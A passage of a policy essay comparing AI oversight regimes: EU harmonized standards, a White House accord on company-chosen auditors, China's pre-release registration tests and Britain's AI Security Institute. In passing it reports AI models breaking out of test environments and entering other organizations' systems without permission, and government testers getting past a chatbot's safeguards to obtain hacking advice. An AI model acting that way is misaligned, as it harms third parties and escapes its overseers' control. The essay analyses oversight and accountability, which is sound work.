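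These powers will matter only if the Commission uses them. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office's first known steps were to ask questions and read the answers, which supports their concern. But four months is too short to conclude that the office will never test a model itself.

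### From the Act to a company's file

For high-risk systems, the EU uses its older method for product safety. The legislature sets essential requirements, and the Commission asks private bodies to write harmonized standards that show how to meet them. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organizations, whose members are national standards bodies, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity applies to an official deciding whether a product is legal, whereas California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care applied to a court hearing a lawsuit.

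The Act treats software for ranking job applicants, for example, as high-risk, so Article 9 requires a company that sells it to manage risk throughout the software's life. The company must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify what level is acceptable.

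JTC 21's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is supposed to make this concrete. The committee could not adopt the existing international standard on AI risk because it covers risks to an organization's own objectives, and a company can meet its objectives while rejecting qualified applicants. The closest model is the medical device standard, ISO 14971. It requires a manufacturer to write down its criteria for acceptable risk, list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and record what it did about them, but the standard does not set the acceptable level of risk.

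If the AI standard follows the same pattern, the company's file might contain an entry for the hazard that the software ranks women lower because many have had career breaks. The company requires women to reach the shortlist at a rate at least 90% of that for equally qualified men. The first test gives 82%, so the company retrains the software, and the second test gives 93%. A manager accepts the remaining risk and signs the entry.

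The company lists the standard in its technical documentation and signs a declaration that the software complies with the Act. It then adds the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. It also enters the software in an EU database and keeps the documentation for ten years. If it had not used the standard, it would have to explain in the documentation how else it met Article 9.

Only the company has decided on 90%. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to keep control of decisions about discrimination. Here the legislature left the decision to the committee writing the standard, and if the standard only prescribes a procedure, the company would decide. If the committee set the number itself, it would give companies clearer guidance but would be making a political choice.

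The AI Act requires an outside assessment before sale only for some AI systems. A notified body, an organization approved by a national authority, does this assessment. AI in many medical devices needs one because the device itself does. A system that identifies people by their faces also needs one, unless the developer has fully applied the harmonized standards. In that case the developer can do the assessment itself, so standards can replace an outside check as well as guide one. Manufacturers choose and pay notified bodies, which are often private companies, but the national authority can suspend or withdraw their approval.

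### The late standards

One of the main arguments for private standard-setting is that it is faster than government. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that standards bodies can respond faster because they don't have to go through official rulemaking and because the engineers who take part see changes coming. Their example of slow government is the AI Act itself, which EU officials spent over a year designing around single-purpose systems and had to rework after ChatGPT appeared.

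The AI Act's standards have been slow too. The Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. JTC 21 did not send its first harmonized standard, on quality management, out for public comment until the end of October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to catch up, letting small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowing publication without the usual second vote.

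The duties for high-risk systems were supposed to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, in a package called the Digital Omnibus, largely because companies would have had to comply without standards. The law that followed delayed the first date by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by a year, to August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission.

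| | Code of practice | Harmonized standards |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | July 2024 | May 2023 |
| Deadline | May 2, 2025 | April 2025 |
| Progress by the end of October 2025 | Published in July 2025 | First draft out for public comment |
| Start of the duties | August 2, 2025, with enforcement a year later | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products |

The comparison is not entirely fair to JTC 21. It had to write standards on ten subjects, for products as different as exam software and surgical robots, and get national delegations to agree on them. The chairs of the code could hear objections and overrule them. Some companies also wanted the delay for its own sake, so the late standards may not have been its only cause. Still, the group appointed by public officials was faster, and a committee that needs years to agree can't claim speed as an advantage over the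 state.

Mueller and Yoo offer a good explanation, though they were explaining a different case. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) planned a set of standards for computer networks in advance, with the support of many governments. The standards were too complicated and lost to the internet's protocols, whose engineers wanted to see working code before approving anything. Mueller and Yoo conclude that writing standards before anyone knows what works can produce bad ones and give only an illusion of safety. JTC 21 was in a similar position because it had to standardize methods for making AI fair and robust while researchers were still arguing about them.

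The code, by contrast, risks going out of date. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, but two years is a long time in AI. The code partly allows for this by asking developers to use current methods instead of naming particular tests.

### Who can overrule the committee

National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21 and vote on its drafts. Since a 2022 change in the law, only these bodies can vote on standards that the Commission has requested, so a multinational company can't vote directly, but it can still send its employees through them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in early 2025, of whom 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The EU subsidizes organizations that represent consumers, workers and environmental groups in standards work, but these organizations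 can only comment.

The Commission cannot dismiss the committee, but it can reject the committee's standards. If a standard does not satisfy the Commission's request, the Commission can decline to list it in the Official Journal, and companies that follow it then get no presumption of conformity. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a standard even after it is listed. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are late or give too little protection to fundamental rights.

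The Commission's threat to write its own specifications is weaker than it looks. When JTC 21 missed the April 2025 deadline, the Commission proposed postponing the law rather than replacing the standards with its own specifications. Writing those specifications would have required the expertise it had sought from CEN and CENELEC.

The EU's Court of Justice has brought harmonized standards closer to ordinary law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a builder had sued its supplier over crushed stone used under a Dublin youth center that later cracked. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU Court could interpret the European standard for such stone. The EU Court held that it could, because a harmonized standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published a reference to it. Private bodies had written the standard, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision.

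The Court also held that the presumption of conformity did not decide the builder's contract claim. Stone could meet the conditions for sale across the EU and still be unfit for what the buyer needed. By the same reasoning, a rejected job applicant could probably still sue under national discrimination law even if the hiring software met every standard. The ruling left open whether the Court could strike down a standard because its content was bad.

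*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) dealt with the right to read standards. Two nonprofits asked the Commission for three standards on toys and one on the nickel in jewelry. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that decision. It reasoned that harmonized standards are part of EU law, so people need to be able to read them to know whether a product complies, and that this public interest outweighs the publisher's commercial one. The ruling covers finished standards, so outsiders still have no right to follow the committee's debates. It also threatens the part of standards bodies' income that comes from selling copies.

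| | Code of practice | Harmonized standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The EU legislature | The EU legislature |
| Who writes the standard? | 13 experts chosen by the AI Office | JTC 21, at the Commission's request |
| Who checks? | The developer, its outside evaluators and the AI Office | Usually the company itself; notified bodies for some products |
| Who pays? | Developers pay for evaluations | Companies pay for their experts' time and for notified bodies |
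| Who can punish a developer? | The Commission | National authorities, mostly |
| Who can dismiss the experts? | The Commission could have rejected their code | Nobody can dismiss JTC 21, but the Commission can refuse its standards; national authorities can remove notified bodies |

### Technical questions and political ones

Critics of harmonized standards say that company representatives outnumber everyone else on the committees that write them, and that decisions about rights end up looking like engineering decisions. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the AI Act's real rule-making would arguably happen in standardization.

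Mueller and Yoo accept much of this. They agree that a test for bias involves a judgment about how much discrimination is acceptable, and that open membership means little to groups that can't afford to send anyone. Large companies employ full-time standards staff. Mueller and Yoo claim only that private standards are better than the realistic alternatives. Government agencies struggle to hire people when new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year. Companies also dominate public rulemaking. One study they cite found that industry had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. And companies' interests differ among chipmakers, model developers and small firms that build on someone else's model.

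The last point is weaker than the others. These companies may disagree about who should pay for a safety test, but they all benefit from keeping it cheap. The point about public agencies is fair, but an agency has to answer comments on its rules and defend them in court, while JTC 21 has no comparable duty to someone like a rejected job applicant.

Mueller and Yoo also explain that a committee can reach consensus over the objections of civil society, because consensus doesn't require unanimity. If civil society groups make up 15% of a committee and most of them object, the other 85% can still declare a consensus after a genuine attempt to meet the objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring agreement within each group of participants instead. This would give consumer and rights groups a veto, which they don't have in JTC 21. It would probably also delay the standards further, and Mueller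 and Yoo acknowledge that openness and speed conflict.

Their case only partly fits the EU, because it depends on standards being voluntary and competing with each other. They argue that companies and customers can abandon a poor standard, as several early browser developers did when they became frustrated with one internet standards body and formed another. They also argue that a company that chose a conspicuously weak standard would risk public anger and stricter laws. The EU gives the presumption of conformity only to standards that the Commission has requested and accepted, and for AI it asked only one pair of organizations to write them. A company may use other methods, but then it loses the presumption. This makes JTC 21's choices much harder to avoid than those of an ordinary standards body, which strengthens the case for making the political choices outside it.

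The Commission could do this without giving up the committee's expertise. For the hiring software, after a public debate and with the European Parliament's approval, its request could specify how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. JTC 21 would then work out how many applicants a test has to include, how to decide who is equally qualified, and how often to repeat the test. Companies would still outnumber everyone else on the committee, but they would have less to gain from their majority.

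## The White House accord: companies hire their own auditors

In the United States, the federal government has left both the political and the technical choices about AI risk largely to the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #83* (2026). The accord is a good test of self-regulation because the companies write the standards and choose their own auditors.

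### What the companies signed

Four chief executives signed for their companies: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Elon Musk signed for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

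1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer wants, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
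4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Public companies also hire auditors to check their accounts, but the law requires these audits and regulates the auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signers left open whether the four layers should eventually become law. Amodei and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, but Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as if it had finished the job, in the view of Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

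The government's side of the arrangement is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It adopted its charter on October 15, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), and has 120 days from then to decide how the government should handle AI.

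That week the task force's leaders told AI companies that inadequate corrections and late reporting of incidents "will not be tolerated". Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) adds that one of them, Emil Michael, will build a system for companies to report breaches and hacks. The task force can therefore question and embarrass a company, but it has no power of its own to fine the company or stop a model.

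### Controls that work "as intended"

The outside auditor has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The accord sets no acceptable level of risk, so the auditor judges the controls by what the company itself intended.

In the pathogen example, an auditor can check whether a developer kept to its own 30% limit. But another developer might set no limit and intend only to record the novices' results. Its auditor could truthfully report that the controls work as intended even if the model doubled the novices' success rate. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit has a similar weakness, though a federal official would at least set minimum requirements.

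The promise about hacking comes closer to specifying an outcome, because a model breaking into a stranger's computers is a failure whatever the company's procedures were. Three of the signers had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission.

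The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write shared safety standards and best practices. The accord does not reserve a place at these meetings for officials, independent experts or the public.

The accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, makes this complaint in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) and warns that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, for example if one hired the firm that had helped design its controls. Desai has an interest here, since stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring work to accredited firms like Schellman. But the gap is real, and California's AB 1405 addresses the same problem by forbidding auditors to evaluate their own work.

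| | Answer under the accord | Does the text give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Each company, within broad areas of risk | Only the areas |
| Who writes the standard? | The companies, separately and together | Yes |
| Who checks? | An internal team and an outside auditor | Yes, but not who qualifies |
| Who pays? | Presumably the company | No |
| Who can punish a developer? | Nobody | It provides no penalty |
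| Who can dismiss the auditor? | Presumably the company | No |

### Deadlines for hiring, but not for finishing

The September text had no dates, but on December 3 the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By December 31, each company should form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and its board committee should aim to meet and review compliance.

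Nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The auditors will also arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check, which is an odd order. An auditor could use January to learn how the company works, but one that helped write the standards that month would then be checking its own work, which is the conflict Desai describes.

The commitments also require controls on how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Faisal also reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded in 2023.

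The deadlines are still an improvement, because a company that has hired no auditor by New Year's Day will have to explain why. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It will be harder to embarrass a company that hires a weak auditor, because outsiders may never learn how little the auditor examined.

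The same announcement shows why that matters. The News International reports in *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) that, after days of speculation that an AI breakthrough had put older encryption at risk, the White House and the companies declared that recent advances posed no immediate, widespread threat to existing cryptography. They may well be right, but people would have more reason to believe this from someone who had seen the evidence and had no stake in the answer.

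### Evaluators inside the companies

Two of the six companies had already let outside evaluators in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given access much like an employee's to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

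OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

This kind of access could reveal things that testing a finished model cannot. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that European officials are now examining happened during testing, before any customer was involved. An evaluator who can read internal records and question engineers might notice a badly sealed test environment, which someone who can only send questions to the released model would almost certainly miss.

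Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, which is fair as far as access goes. But bank examiners work for public agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot make them leave. METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and METR cannot make the company fix anything.

METR's right to publish unwelcome findings is the closest thing to a sanction in these arrangements, since bad publicity can count as a consequence in Bovens's account of accountability. Narrow redactions would leave most of a critical report intact, but "confidential information" could cover a great deal at an AI company, where the details of training are usually secret. The value of OpenAI's arrangement will therefore depend on how sparingly the company redacts. OpenAI can only request a delay in publication, but an evaluator who hopes to keep working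 with the company has a reason to agree.

Evaluators are aware of the problem. In the discussion below *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the research group Redwood says that losing its official relationships with developers would be "a bummer" but would not threaten its existence. An organization that works mainly inside the companies would have more reason to worry. METR now works inside two of them, and if it fell out with one, it might worry about losing access to the other. Money creates a similar dependence, as evidence on auditors in other industries shows.

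### Whether voluntary promises last

The best-known test of a voluntary safety promise failed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge on safeguards. The company cited competition, while the Just Security essay treats the change as an example of the conflict of interest in self-regulation.

Both readings can be true. If rivals would carry on anyway, a careful company that stops may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But this was just as true when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to stop is easy to keep until a model comes close to triggering it, and then the company that would lose out by stopping also decides whether to keep the promise.

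The accord partly answers Anthropic's objection, because six rivals made the same commitments on the same day. The companies agreed to hire auditors, which is cheap for businesses of their size, but the accord does not commit them to hold back a model, the expensive step that Anthropic was unwilling to take alone. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign.

Signing the accord is also weak evidence of a company's willingness to accept scrutiny. Meta and xAI both signed it, although they rejected all or part of the EU's code of practice, which, unlike the accord, is backed by a binding law.

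On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. According to Duball's summary, executives had also pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks. If the report is accurate, some OpenAI employees saw the danger but could not make the company act on it. The accord's second layer might fail in the same way, since a company can form a safety team and ignore it. The third and fourth layers would help if the auditor could speak to such employees in private and take their warnings to the board.

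Companies do share bad news when the law doesn't require it, but they decide how much to share. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents that damaged their reputations. Anthropic and OpenAI also volunteered documents to the EU's AI Office, though not enough to satisfy it.

The promises are also less voluntary than they look, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. A company that writes its new controls into its framework must legally follow them. Lawsuits add pressure, and Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack. The accord does not impose strong liability or regulation, or end the race between developers. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only those measures will reduce the danger.

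### What an auditor can find out

A competent auditor with good access can already answer some questions by examining records and equipment, such as whether the test environment had a live internet connection, whether staff ran the promised tests before release, and who overruled the engineer who objected. Several of the past year's incidents suggest that these questions are worth asking.

Establishing that a model is safe is much harder. Despite work by academics, companies, governments and civil society, building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). The center, a US nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, adds that assessors struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree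 about which risks matter most.

In the pathogen example, the cheapest test would be a written exam in virology. But a model could do well on it and still be little use to a novice in the lab, while a model with a lower score could be very good at explaining what went wrong from a photograph of a failed experiment. The laboratory trial with two groups of novices would measure more directly how much a model helps, but it would have to use harmless organisms, and its volunteers might be less determined than a terrorist. With either test, people would still have to judge what the results imply about the real danger.

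Auditors can also miss rare behavior. Suppose a model tries to break out of its test environment once in every 1,000 tasks, and an auditor watches it do 300. The chance that the auditor sees no attempt is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so seeing none would prove very little, although a single break-out would prove that the model can do it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, the auditor would need about 3,000 tasks. If customers then gave the model ten million tasks, and it behaved the same way, they could expect about 10,000 attempts.

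AI auditing is a young profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a more systematic method, in which assessors map who is responsible for each stage of a system's life, interview those people, and grade both the development process and its results against a table of best practices. The paper tests this method on two ordinary AI systems, neither of which is a frontier model that can find its own route to the internet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the most capable systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

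Auditors also need agreed standards to audit against. Without them, an audit may become an assessment of many factors instead of a yes-or-no check, according to *independent evaluations* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. Readers of such an assessment need to know what the auditor examined and how, but the accord does not require the companies to publish that information or the audits themselves.

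In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside checks could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

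The accord is open to all three dangers. Each company can negotiate the scope of its own audit. The accord names only catastrophic or criminal risks, so an auditor could ignore discrimination or harm to children and still comply with it. A company could also show a narrow, favorable report to customers and courts as proof that it had been careful. Clear rules on scope and publication would reduce these dangers, and the signers could adopt some in January.

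### The case for letting companies go first

One respectable argument for self-regulation rests on the weaknesses of evaluation just described. If nobody yet knows which tests work, a legislature that wrote today's tests into law could oblige companies to keep running bad ones. The Frontier Model Forum makes a version of this argument in a report on outside assessment, which calls for the science and practice of evaluation to advance alongside longer-term standards. The Forum speaks for the industry, but its argument is supported by experience in Europe, where JTC 21 missed its deadline while trying to standardize methods that researchers were still arguing about.

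This is a better argument against writing detailed tests into law than against requiring audits. Without specifying any tests, Congress could require every large developer to hire an auditor with no conflicts of interest, give that auditor full access and publish the result. Those rules would not become obsolete when the models changed.

The companies can also move faster than legislators. If they meet the December dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing the accord. California's agency has until 2028 to work out how to approve its IVOs, and Illinois's compulsory audits start that year. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI obsolete, according to Duball. Speed is an advantage when models improve this quickly, but so far the companies have only made promises, and the audits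 themselves have no deadline.

Trump also argued that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says more carefully that internal teams know their systems deeply, and that outside assessments can complement their work but not replace it. That seems right, and few advocates of outside checks want to abolish internal ones. The Forum also concedes that outsiders may know more than the developer in highly specialized or classified fields. Biological weapons are an obvious example, and one of the risks that people most want checked.

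A company may also show more to an evaluator it has invited than to an inspector who could fine it. METR's position at Anthropic is some evidence for this, since no American law required Anthropic to offer anything like it. But the FRONTIER Act would legally require developers to give IVOs access to unredacted records and staff, so mandatory evaluations can also provide good access. The law would also cover developers that would never invite an evaluator.

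*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path toward a standard for self-regulation but notes that it leaves questions unanswered. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Such a body could turn the companies' private meetings into published rules that its members had to follow. To make it answer to the public as well, Congress would have to give an agency the legal power to reject its rules, because the task force has no such power.

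## Direct state regulation: China's registration system and government test institutes

Under the White House accord, AI companies choose the auditors who check their models, while under the third-way model, government-licensed experts would check them. The argument for the third way depends on the premise that governments can't do this work themselves. China and Britain have each tried. Chinese officials decide whether a chatbot may open to the public. A British government laboratory tests the most advanced models before release but has no say in whether they are released.

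### Registration before release

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* came into force on August 15, 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued them jointly with six other agencies. A company must assess the security of any AI service that could influence public opinion, and register the service with the Administration, before offering it to the public. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every public chatbot.

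The measures state principles, such as upholding "core socialist values" and preventing discrimination. For the tests, officials rely on a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. A technical committee of officials, state laboratories and companies wrote it, so even the Chinese state gets outside help with this part of the job. A company has to build three sets of questions and try a random sample of each on its model:

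| Type of question | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test keeps a company from passing with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system and history.

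The company runs the tests itself or hires an outside firm, then sends the results to the Administration's provincial office. Officials try out the model before the application goes to Beijing for a final decision. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials had come to its offices to test its model. The officials failed the model the first time without giving a clear reason and passed it the second, and the process took months.

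The system registered about one new service a day between the end of 2024 and November 2025, as the Administration's count rose from 302 to more than 600. Several hundred smaller applications that use an already registered model have gone through a simpler local procedure. Europe's JTC 21 was still drafting its standards during this time. Chinese regulators have an easier job because they rarely have to defend their rules in court, but their record is evidence against the claim that governments are always too slow.

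### What the Chinese tests miss

The standard lists 31 risks, 17 of which concern discrimination or what it considers violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading obscenity. The others include theft of trade secrets, invasion of privacy, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Apart from the censorship, the list is reasonable for a consumer chatbot, and no American law requires such a broad check before release.

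The standard's list of 31 risks is poorly suited to catastrophic risk. In the pathogen example, the standard doesn't test whether a model gives a novice real help in the laboratory. A 90% pass rate may be tolerable for insults, but it makes little sense for weapons, because a single complete answer could be enough for someone to make one. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. If the company spread its sample evenly over the 31 risks, each would get about 32 questions, and the model could fail every question on three of them.

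The tests also measure only a model's answers, which a company can often fix with a filter. They would not reveal whether an AI agent breaks into other people's computers. The measures exempt research and development that does not provide a service to the public, so they would not cover an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agent during testing. In September 2025 the standards committee published a framework that discusses loss of control and the misuse of biological knowledge, but nobody has to follow it.

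New legislation might close some of these gaps. ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* reports that on November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That includes training and internal use, which the 2023 measures largely leave alone. The announcement leaves open which risks the standards will cover and who will test for them. So far, China has shown that a state can run a compulsory system quickly and on a large scale, but it has shown much less about whether officials can judge the most dangerous abilities.

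### The British laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute is better evidence on that point. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in November 2023, and it studies cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and manipulation of people. It lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in annual funding, and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a British government institute whose staff came from the intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. They took about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published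 its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

In December the institute published the results of its hardest cybersecurity test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weakness for a model to find. The institute spent five months building it with a private security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 runs that finished. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

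The test conditions favored the models. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the safeguards that ordinary users face. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. Even so, the institute could check one of the most serious judgments a developer makes. OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cyber ability, and the institute concluded that the evidence supported that rating.

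This work is strong evidence that a government can employ people who understand frontier AI. The test does support the weaker criticism that even very good public experts have trouble keeping up. It took five months of work, and the best models passed it at the first attempt. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that they had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". But a private expert body would have had the same trouble, since the models improved faster than the state of the art in testing.

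The American equivalent, the Commerce Department's CAISI, is much smaller. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and the department renamed it in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million. The British institute gets about $88 million a year, nearly nine times as much, although leading AI developers are based in the United States. CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. It writes voluntary standards and cannot order a company to do anything.

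### Knowing and compelling

The British institute can't order a company to do anything either. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released the model the following week, and the institute published its results on December 1. If its experts had thought the release was reckless, they could have told OpenAI and the government, but neither they nor any minister had the legal power to stop it.

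Their knowledge also depends on what developers choose to show them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that Britain's institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that its early access to models has been under threat. According to The New York Times, its researchers don't learn how developers trained the leading models. The METR members now working inside Anthropic may therefore see more of that company than British officials do.

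In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that this was not enough. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model, verify a developer's safety claims, or halt a release. It also points out that nobody has defined an acceptable level of risk. The committee thinks the government should decide this and answer to Parliament for it.

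In October, British ministers proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). But on December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would make independent testing compulsory, because Britain might lose access to models developed abroad if it acted alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since the power to test a particular model doesn't require ministers to test all of them.

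Reynolds's worry is serious for a country whose AI mostly comes from the United States and China, because a developer could leave Britain out of a launch. Leaving out the EU, whose AI Office already has powers to demand access and fine developers, would be much harder. Avoiding the United States would be close to impossible, because the leading Western developers have their staff and much of their computing there. The American government has the most legal leverage over these companies, but it has given its own testers only about $10 million.

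Some people who want more regulation still wouldn't give the government's test institute regulatory powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that such powers would threaten the test institute's reputation as a trusted and independent technical body. Engineers may well speak more freely to testers who can't fine their employer. A government could give the powers to a separate office that would use the test institute's findings, but developers would soon realize this, and some of the candor would disappear anyway. Testers would need that candor less if they had a legal right to see records and models.

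### A license to release a model

A licensing agency would have both the expertise and the power. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a new drug off the market until its maker shows it is safe and effective. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt proposed a similar agency for some algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licenses.

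Stein and Dunlop developed the comparison in *Safe before sale* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute. They want developers to pass approval gates at several stages, regulators to keep monitoring models after release, and industry fees to help fund the oversight.

The main attraction of licensing is that the developer has to produce evidence that a model is safe before putting it on the market. Without a license requirement, a regulator has to show that the model is dangerous before it can act, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. The best-known example of licensing working this way is thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug in 1960 and 1961 because the company's safety data were inadequate, and it caused thousands of birth defects in countries that had allowed it. Kelsey didn't have to prove that the drug was harmful, because she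 could recognize poor evidence and had the authority to refuse approval on that basis.

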